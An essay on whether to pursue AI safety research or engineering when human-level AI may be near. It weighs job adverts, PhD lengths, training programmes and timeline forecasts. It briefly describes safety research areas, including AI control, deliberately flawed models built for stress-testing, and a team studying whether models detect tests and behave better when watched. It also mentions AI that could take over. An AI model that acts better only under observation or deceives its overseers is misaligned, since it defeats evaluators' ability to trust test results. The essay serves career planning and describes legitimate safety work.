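# Research or engineering: choosing a career in AI safety when human-level AI may be near

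## The choice between safety research and safety engineering

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Most of the field's technical staff work as either safety researchers or safety engineers. Researchers choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results. Engineers build and run the software for those experiments, as well as the safeguards in models that the public already uses. Researchers traditionally train by earning a doctorate, while a strong programmer can become a useful engineer much sooner. Human-level AI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For someone who expects it soon, a few extra years of training may matter a great deal, because safety work done after it arrives may come too late.

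Tom Lieberum (2021) put this choice to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* He had one year left of a master's in AI at the University of Amsterdam and had planned to apply for safety-relevant PhD positions, then become a research scientist at an organisation that cared about safety. But recent progress in AI had shortened his timeline, meaning his probability distribution over when some AI milestone would arrive. He put the chance of human-level AI within 15 years at about 50%. A PhD would take four or five years, and engineering seemed to need much less preparation.

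On these figures, the engineer starts work in 2022 and the researcher in 2026 or 2027, and human-level AI has even odds of arriving by 2036. If it arrived in 2036, the engineer would have had 14 years of work and the researcher nine or ten. If it arrived in 2027, the researcher would have had almost none.

Years of work are only part of the answer, though, since a year of one job may be worth more than a year of the other. Lieberum thought the choice hinged on three things:

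- his personal fit for engineering compared with research;
- the marginal value of an engineer compared with a researcher in the years directly before human-level AI;
- the marginal value of an engineer one year from then, compared with that of a researcher in five or six years.

He separated the last two because the value of each role might change a lot once human-level AI was clearly near, or had already arrived in some areas of work. Engineers could be scarce today and superfluous in a decade, or the reverse. He was torn about which role suited him better. He enjoyed research more than pure engineering, but he didn't dislike engineering. He also worried that other applicants would be better programmers, though he said he could fix that fairly easily with practice.

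### What the work is, who pays for it, and what one more person adds

Developers train a large AI model on vast amounts of data and then have to find out what it does, because they don't write its behaviour line by line. Much safety work consists of testing the model, for example to see whether it will help with a crime or deceive the people who check its work. The rest aims to prevent such behaviour. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists a fair sample of topics in its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. "Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to keep a model honest when it knows more than its supervisors. "AI control" aims to keep a system harmless even in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. In stress-testing, staff deliberately create a model with a flaw to study how such a flaw might arise by accident.

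The best-known employers are the companies that build the most advanced models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all have their own safety teams. In May 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues, writing for MATS, a mentorship programme for future safety researchers, listed other kinds of employer: small technical organisations with fewer than ten staff, growing ones with ten to thirty, university laboratories, and organisations that work on governance. Some researchers work independently on grants. Governments also hire researchers and engineers, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models and advises ministers, is a large employer of both.

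Two of Lieberum's three questions depend on marginal value, which is how much one more person in a role adds compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose a safety team has one opening. The best applicant would do work worth 100 units a year, and the runner-up would do work worth 90. The team would have had 90 without the best applicant, so that person's marginal value is 10, even if they feel responsible for all 100. If there had been no other suitable applicant, the post would have stayed empty and the marginal value would have been 100.

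If the runner-up fills another safety post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does 60 units of work there, the two of them together produce 160 units. Without the first hire, she alone would have produced 90, so the first hire has made a difference of 70.

Whether researchers or engineers have done more for AI safety so far doesn't show which the field needs more now. Even if researchers have made most of the progress, the field could gain more from one extra engineer if it has plenty of good candidates for research posts and can't fill its engineering ones. A shortage of people in a role is therefore better evidence of how much one more would add than the role's prestige is.

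### A day in each job

One team at the AI Security Institute studies whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and whether it behaves better when it can. If so, its test results will make it look better behaved than it is. The institute advertised for both kinds of worker for this team in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a closing date of 7 June 2026. The two days described below are invented, but the duties come from the advert.

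The researcher starts the day by reading a new paper, which reports that models misbehave less when a task looks artificial. The artificial tasks in it are also shorter, so she worries that length alone could explain the effect. She drafts a one-page proposal for a cleaner comparison between two equally long versions of one task, one with the telltale signs of a test and one written to look like ordinary office work. After lunch she reads sixty transcripts from an earlier run. In a dozen of them, the model refused to act because it had misread its instructions, not because it suspected a test. Excluding those halves the apparent effect. She spends the last hour of the day arguing with a colleague about whether what remains is worth another month of work.

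The engineer first fixes a run that crashed overnight. The team wants 20,000 conversations with a model too large for a single chip, and the code that splits the model across eight chips fails when a conversation gets too long. He finds the fault, adds an automatic check for it and restarts the run. Then he returns to his main job for the week, building a tool that lets anyone on the team launch the two-version comparison on a new model in minutes instead of days. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, has drafted half of the tool. He rejects one piece of the draft because it would silently drop failed conversations, which would skew the results because the failures are not random.

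A researcher's typical failure is a well-run experiment on an unimportant question, which is why the AI Security Institute asks its scientists for "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. An engineer's typical failure is a system that is slow, breaks or produces wrong numbers without anyone noticing. The dropped conversations also show why it helps if the engineer understands the research, since someone who saw only a software task might well have accepted the draft.

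Some safety engineers don't run experiments. Anthropic's job listing *Software Engineer, Safeguards* includes building systems that detect unwanted behaviour among the businesses that use its models in their products. Some of these systems enforce the rules automatically, and analysts review cases on internal dashboards that the engineers also build. The engineers contribute to research by reporting patterns of abuse to the teams that train the next model to resist them, but their own work produces defences used at scale rather than findings.

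### Jones's case that the line had dissolved

When Lieberum wrote, people already disputed the idea that scientists have the ideas and engineers carry them out. Less than four months later an engineer at Anthropic, Andy Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, advertised a longer post arguing that AI safety was short of engineers in particular. He wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers, but a lack of great engineers was what limited its safety work, and that people at several other safety organisations had told him the same.

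His explanation starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Before it, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly just predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was weak by later standards, but it was general enough that it might already have some of the problems they feared in future systems, so they could run experiments. Those experiments needed custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had worked on their software engineering skills.

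Jones thought that many engineers stayed away from AI safety because they imagined a workplace where researchers create the interesting prototypes and hand them to engineers to clean up. Some applied for research posts instead, where interviewers judged them on the wrong things and they did worse than they should have. He reported that Anthropic had no hard distinction between the two roles. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs of a model's improvement during training, and testing changes to model design. One of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another. He also pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers.

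*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, credits its first two authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, in its list of contributions with both building the training infrastructure and running the experiments on it. The team wanted to know what would happen if they made a language model about ten times larger than earlier models of the same kind, and to find out they first had to build a system that could train it. Training the largest version took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of its predecessor GPT-2, had needed only tens.

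GPT-3 is imperfect evidence about safety careers because the project aimed to extend what AI could do, and its central question was about scale, which favours engineers most. Many safety questions are different. For example, whether a test of honesty really measures honesty is a conceptual question that a bigger computer cluster won't settle. The anecdotes from inside Anthropic are more relevant, but they come from a man who was recruiting engineers at the time and had good reason to make the job sound interesting. The safest conclusion is that engineers and researchers who run experiments on large models do much of each other's work, and that an engineer in this area can end up leading research.

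Jones asked readers whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch, the shared software researchers use to build and train their models. This test is hard because the code is large and written by strangers, and its maintainers reject careless changes. Jones liked it because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day, and he told anyone who could pass it that the main safety labs wanted to interview them immediately. In person, he also asked candidates for their thoughts on AI and the future, and passed those whose answers were nuanced and well thought out.

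Such a test is attractive for someone in Lieberum's position because it is quick. He could learn a good deal about whether the engineering path was open to him by spending a few weeks on a real bug, whereas he might need years of a PhD to learn as much about research. Jones was describing the shortage in the autumn of 2021, about 18 months after experiments of this kind became possible, when hardly anyone had had time to train for them. We would need to look at more recent hiring to know whether his claim still holds in 2026.

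### Where employers draw the line in 2026

Anthropic has largely kept to Jones's view. On an earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team*, the company wrote that the boundary between engineering and research "has dissolved with the advent of large models", and that engineers and researchers shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". It added that applicants still fell into two clusters, one with a lot of engineering experience and the other with a lot of research experience, and that it had designed separate interviews for each. The current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer includes the remark about the boundary but still advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much say once hired. About half of the technical staff have PhDs.

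So even at the employer that distinguishes least between research and engineering, candidates have to choose which kind of role to apply for. The alignment post described earlier comes closest to combining the two. The company was still advertising it on 30 June 2026, under the title *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, to people who could describe themselves as both a scientist and an engineer.

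Elsewhere, employers still distinguish research from engineering, but they divide the work differently, sometimes even between teams at the same organisation. On the AI Security Institute's model-testing team, scientists propose and design the experiments, while engineers make them faster and larger. In the institute's *Research Engineer* advert for its Societal Impacts team, however, engineers "design, implement and run experiments" alongside the scientists. One sample project is a study in which several people and several AI systems converse and play a game together. Anthropic also has engineering posts without "research" in the title, such as *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure*.

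| Post | Main duties | What the employer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scientist, Model Transparency (AI Security Institute) | Propose and design experiments, analyse results, write reports | Hands-on research with language models, strong research proposals, research taste |
| Research Engineer, Model Transparency (AI Security Institute) | Scale up experiments, automate work, build shared tools | Production-quality Python, experience of systems that support machine-learning research |
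| Research Engineer, Societal Impacts (AI Security Institute) | Design, build and run experiments with research scientists | Maintainable Python, plus data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development |
| Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science (Anthropic) | Build and run experiments, build tools, contribute ideas and writing to papers | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience |
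| Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure (Anthropic) | Build and run data storage, metrics and review tools for monitoring models | Four to ten or more years as a software engineer |

The institute invites applicants for the first two posts from anywhere "along the spectrum" between them, and asks only which way they lean. It expects applicants for both posts to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of their work, a requirement that would have made no sense in 2021.

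Google DeepMind separates the two roles more traditionally, by qualification. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. Its *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* requires a PhD in computer science, security or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. A more senior post outside safety, *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI* (2026), adds two years of leading a research agenda. People without a doctorate can qualify through equivalent practical experience, but someone who wants to be a research scientist at Google DeepMind has a much stronger reason to get one than someone who wants to do alignment research at Anthropic.

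A newer boundary, between research and production, may matter more than the old one. A MATS follow-up to its 2024 work, drawing on interviews from late 2025, describes the two as distinct roles at the companies that build the most advanced models. Researchers try out new approaches to safety. Production staff put the successful ones into the model that customers use, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders cannot study production work, which requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. The companies fill many of these posts with their own engineers.

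This fits the adverts quite well. Engineers who build experiments work closely with researchers, and in some teams the two titles are interchangeable. Running safeguards for a public product is a different job that requires different training, and Jones's argument that engineering and research have merged doesn't apply to it. This also makes engineering somewhat less attractive as the quick option, because a new graduate who can fix a bug in PyTorch may be a plausible research engineer but doesn't have four years' experience in a software job.

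### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

A job title doesn't reveal much about how somebody contributes to research. To capture this, yams and colleagues used interviews with people across the field to sort safety workers into three types. They meant the types as a rough guide, and noted that experienced people are often hard to place because their abilities converge.

A *Connector* creates new research directions. Connectors work out what we could learn about the larger problem from an experiment, and use their own theories to choose between lines of research. The examples given include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments themselves. They tend to take a long time to produce anything useful, because they first have to absorb and debate many competing ideas about how advanced AI might fail.

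An *Iterator* runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next one. Ethan Perez is the main example, and others include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. Beginning Iterators can be useful early by working on other people's questions. The better ones develop research taste, until they can predict an experiment's result and already know what they'll run next when a computer is free.

*Amplifiers* know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects, or by communicating. They multiply the output of the people they work with.

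The division between Connectors and Iterators doesn't match the division between research and engineering posts. Ethan Perez and Chris Olah are researchers in the ordinary sense. A scientist with a PhD who spends five years testing ideas from a supervisor's agenda is doing an Iterator's work, whatever the job title. Yams and colleagues also found that Iterators had nearly always proved themselves in another field first, often as fast, productive engineers. Anthropic's alignment post carries both titles and is a job for an Iterator. An Amplifier could be a research manager, or an engineer who leads the team that builds everyone else's tools. An engineer who keeps a monitoring system running for a public product doesn't fit any of the three categories well, since the scheme describes strengths in research.

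On this view, Lieberum treated whether to do research and whether to do a PhD as a single decision. He saw research as the slow path because it required a PhD. For a Connector, a slow path is hard to avoid, with or without the degree. It is much less clear that an Iterator needs those years. Someone who wants to run experiments on large models could do so as a doctoral student, or could do much the same work several years earlier as a research engineer. The delay that worried him is most useful to someone who wants to set the research questions.

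## When human-level AI may arrive, and which date matters for a career

Lieberum gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, by 2036. Forecasters in late 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2047, but they disagree less than this range suggests because they are often predicting different events. One may mean when AI can do every task, another when it can do AI research without human help, and a third when it transforms society. These events could happen years apart and would affect a safety career differently.

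### Three milestones

Human-level AI is the most demanding of the three. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, calls it "high-level machine intelligence" and requires the AI to do every task unaided. A system could be better at AI research than any human and still fail this test because it couldn't fix a boiler.

Automated AI R&D covers only the work of developing better AI. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes it as a leading model training its own successor with no human involved. The "automated AI researcher" in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) would instead work under human supervision, although Fortune (2026) reported that it could set its own research questions.

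The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, divides automated AI R&D into steps, which makes it easier to compare the two careers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) covers the "Superhuman AI Researcher". At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

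In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. He chose this threshold because most plans for making AI go well need to produce results before AI reaches it.

Transformative AI could arrive before human-level AI, because a system wouldn't have to master every task to take over. It could also arrive long after AI R&D is automated. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord told Robert Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligent system might be like a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He thought it might need from six months to 20 years to become competent, depending on the job.

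### Why an engineer's date may differ from a researcher's

Safety workers can stop being useful because AI does their job better, or because it is too late for the job to help. Human-level AI would, by definition, replace both engineers and researchers. Once transformative AI arrived, it would be too late for either to help prepare for it. Before then, the two roles would stay useful for different lengths of time, depending on how AI R&D becomes automated. The date that matters for an engineer is closest to the arrival of the Automated Coder, and for a researcher, to that of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

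AI will probably automate engineering before research. By May 2026 Clark believed that AI could already automate perhaps all of AI engineering, but he was unsure how much of AI research it could do. In his account, the field mostly advances when people make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. It only occasionally needs a new idea such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and he had seen little sign that AI could supply one. In September, OpenAI similarly said that its agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

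People can still be useful after either milestone is reached. Both milestones compare AI working without humans to humans working without AI, but a person's marginal value depends on how much they add to what the AI can do alone. Suppose a company's AI could do 60 units of work a year alone, its engineers could do 50 without AI, and together they do 100. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, but the engineers still add 40 units.

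AI may also take longer to replace safety researchers than other AI researchers, although OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could do safety research too. Test scores usually show when an idea has made a model more capable, but it is much harder to check whether an idea has made a model safe. Ord told Wiblin that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than work on alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend. If so, human safety researchers would still have plenty to do after AI had taken over the rest of the field, but they would have less time to do it.

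In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027 for the Automated Coder and about the end of 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. On these forecasts, AI would replace researchers roughly a year after engineers. A PhD takes much longer than that, so that gap alone wouldn't justify starting one.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The most distant date in common use comes from a survey of AI researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Their median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

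This 69-year gap is strange. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines *could* be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and AI that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation. The answers seem to have depended heavily on the wording, so 2047 is rather weak evidence about the real date. The survey also dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work.

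| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
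| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | Automated AI R&D | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lieberum | 2021 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2036 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

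OpenAI's date is a company goal with no probability attached, but it deserves some weight because, by its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, on time. Clark added that if automated AI R&D hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental flaw that will take human invention to fix. In that case, people who can find new research directions would be more valuable than his headline figure suggests.

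In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models could complete longer coding tasks than the group had expected. By August, his median had moved to November 2027. One method behind the August forecast uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and thought that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because he also weighed other methods and evidence.

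His colleagues were much less certain. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2049.

The November forecast followed a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated this in several ways. Most put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although one that relied on employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. That isn't a safe assumption, because more than half of AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers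 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Other people drew weaker conclusions from the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that, or if it would fail if things took longer. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objected to the jump from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Many people with long timelines think that step will be slow because it needs data from fields outside AI research, and faster progress inside Anthropic can't show that they are wrong.

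I find Tadepalli's objection persuasive, and it matters for careers.

The METR report is a reason to move up estimates of when AI could replace engineers and researchers at AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence of when AI will transform society.

Lieberum's median of 2036 is now near the middle of the range, two years before Ord's and 11 before the survey's. Lieberum had 15 years until that date in 2021, while a student who holds the same view today has about ten. If that student starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027, they will finish in 2032. The Automated Coder will almost certainly have arrived by then, according to Kokotajlo's August figures. According to Ord's, there is a somewhat more than one in five chance that transformative AI will have arrived.

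### How well earlier forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd thought anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

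Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but they still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was further off, with a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

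Forecasts over shorter periods have held up better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The only clear miss was 20 percentage points too low. But even a specialist's forecast can become outdated within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too conservative.

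Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. Todd still ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

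This record is a reason for students to be suspicious of late dates for automated AI R&D, particularly from superforecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

Forecasters' track record is weaker evidence about transformative AI, because most of their errors were about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

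The maths results may also narrow the gap between the engineer's date and the researcher's. Clark put the chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2027 at only 30% because AI had shown so little creativity, and in May his best examples of it were a few modest results in mathematics. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But mathematicians had already chosen those problems, and a proof is unusually easy to check, whereas a safety researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking and often has no clear test of whether an answer is right.

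### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks that most people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long. His argument in the Forethought essay goes roughly as follows:

1. The evidence is too thin to settle when transformative AI will arrive, and smart, well-informed people still disagree about it.
2. When you disagree with people as well informed as you are, they turn out to see things more clearly about half the time. If you give only a narrow range of dates, you are giving them almost no chance of being right.
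3. Many of these people are very uncertain themselves.
4. Your own probability distribution should therefore be wide.
5. You should judge a plan by how it does across that whole distribution, not just in the most likely year.

Ord's main example of an uncertain expert was Kokotajlo. In early 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. By this forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

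Ord warns against two bad responses to this uncertainty. Some people pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Others wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

The second step is the weakest. As Ord points out, some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different milestones, and Todd's results suggest that some groups of forecasters deserve more trust than others. But the events of November support Ord's point about overconfidence. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. The result surprised the group, whose distribution had been too narrow on the early side.

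### A book that takes five years to matter

Ord once thought there was no time to write another book before transformative AI. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. But he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, which left about a 4 in 5 chance that the book would have its effect in time. The risk of being too late therefore reduced the book's expected value by about a fifth, far less than he had assumed.

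The same calculation shows how valuable a slow project must be to beat one with immediate results. If the chance of transformative AI arriving before the slow project produces results is *q*, the project keeps a share 1 − *q* of its value, so it must be worth at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as much as the immediate one. With Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. In his July interview with Wiblin, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, in which case it would have to be worth at least twice as much. He didn't think this would rule out many of the best slow projects, since some could have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives.

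Ord lists a PhD, foundational research and founding an organisation among the things that take years to pay off. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time once they allowed for AI timelines. He bases this on his observation that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also accepts that safety work done now has an advantage because fewer people are doing it.

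Comparing a PhD to the book makes the PhD look somewhat safer than it is. If transformative AI arrives in year six, the book has already had much of its effect, while a researcher who finished a PhD in year five has worked for only one year. The researcher needs transformative AI to arrive after both the PhD and a good part of a career.

### The replies

One commenter agreed that timeline distributions should be wide but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines, mainly because work has more leverage there. They also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI came late, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came early. Someone else doubted this, arguing that companies such as Anthropic use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify pushing it forward, which does harm if there was more time. That objection applies directly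 to an engineer considering a job at such a company.

Another reader complained that Ord's threshold was too vague, since people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord replied that he wanted the date by which safety work must have had its effect, and that no precise definition captured it. If he had asked when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, the answer would have depended on the last few jobs, and people might keep doing some of those for legal or personal reasons. His vague threshold is probably better for someone choosing a career, because it at least concerns the right deadline.

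The commenter who favoured short timelines most directly challenged the idea that expert disagreement should change your forecast. They gave full automation of AI R&D about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and didn't think deferring to other experts changed this much. Deference made the distribution a little wider and the median a little later, but it also raised the probability of very early dates. On these figures, if transformative AI followed soon after automated AI R&D, a five-year project would keep only about half its value, so it would have to be twice as good as a quick one to match it.

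## How long each path takes before it produces useful work

Lieberum's dilemma depends on engineering being the faster path. It usually is for an experienced programmer, but some engineering jobs take a new graduate longer to reach than a PhD takes to finish.

Lead time is the time between starting on a path and doing useful work. It includes learning the skills, getting hired and becoming productive in the job. Someone who studies machine learning for three months, applies for jobs for five and needs two more to learn an employer's code has a lead time of ten months. The stages can overlap, because people apply for jobs while they are still learning, and some do useful work before they get a job.

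### The length of a PhD

A computer science PhD usually takes between five and six years. According to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US government's science statistics centre, the median 2024 graduate finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme and 6.8 years after starting graduate school. The 5.7 years include time spent on a master's if it was in the same field at the same university.

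European students often have a master's before they begin, but they aren't much quicker. In the Netherlands, where Lieberum was studying, computing PhDs took an average of 65.9 months, or five and a half years, according to *PhD graduates; experiences and duration PhD track*, which is based on a 2019 survey by the national statistics office, CBS. Most Dutch PhD contracts last only four years, according to *Four-year contract, five+ years of work* (2025), a report by the PhD candidates' network PNN. In Germany, *Sprint oder Marathon?* (2021), a study by the German Research Foundation (DFG), gives a median of 60 months in computer science, systems and electrical engineering, compared with 51 months across all subjects. Britain may be faster, since its main public research funder, UKRI, usually supports full-time students for three to four years, although some presumably finish after their funding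 ends.

Lieberum's estimate of four or five years was therefore optimistic. If he had started in autumn 2022 and taken the Dutch average, he would finish in early 2028. Doctoral students in an earlier German survey, cited by the DFG, were also optimistic, expecting to finish about half a year sooner than they did.

These averages also leave out people who never finish. The DFG followed more than 4,000 people who began doctorates in 2012 in research groups it funded. By 2018 about 76% had finished, including some whose theses it found only by searching the national library. The group covered all subjects, and a few more people finished soon afterwards, but it is reasonable to allow for roughly a one in four chance of not having a doctorate six years after starting.

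### What doctoral students produce before they graduate

One reply to Lieberum in 2021 pointed out that a researcher's usefulness grows gradually rather than starting at graduation. A PhD consists mostly of research, and students publish as they go. Suppose a student spends the first year learning the field, then does half as much useful safety work each year as a full-time researcher until graduating after five and a half years. The student produces 2.25 years' worth of work by graduation, which is 3.25 years less than a full-time researcher would produce in the same period. If AI overtook human researchers at the end of the third year, the student would already have done one year's worth.

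The figure of one half is a guess, and the true share depends heavily on the topic. Lieberum was considering a PhD on how neural networks generalise, or on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both subjects matter to safety, but a student in either could easily spend years on papers that do little for it. A student whose supervisor works on AI safety is in a much better position.

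Students can also leave a PhD early. Another reader advised Lieberum to apply to safety organisations and PhD programmes at the same time, take a safety job if he got one, and otherwise start the PhD and keep reapplying. A research engineer similarly writes in *How to be an AI safety research engineer* that a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing, and that a student who gets the chance to do real research at a lab should take it. For a student who follows this advice, the length of the degree matters less than how soon a good offer comes.

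The two paths also lead to different jobs. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD would be on track to become a research lead, while a strong software engineer could apply right away for jobs contributing to empirical research. Comparing the years it takes to become a research lead with the months it takes to get a first engineering job exaggerates the engineer's head start, because the engineer may need several more years to reach the same level of responsibility.

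Some people have become useful researchers much faster. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a post about planning a research career, thought that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had backgrounds in machine learning or AI, and that several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. These are anecdotes about people who succeeded, with no count of the newcomers who achieved nothing in their first year. According to the post, many people who rush into AI safety don't have enough research experience to make much difference if time is short.

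### Short training programmes

A newcomer who doesn't want to spend years on a degree can try one of several short programmes. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety work. MATS and Anthropic's fellowship give fellows a mentor and a research project, so they may do useful work while they train. But getting in is hard. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

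| Programme | Length | Admission | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 571 applications, 30 offers | 26 finished; 6 had safety jobs confirmed and 6 were in hiring processes |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, with a 6–12 month extension for most fellows | 2,203 applications, 126 offers | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
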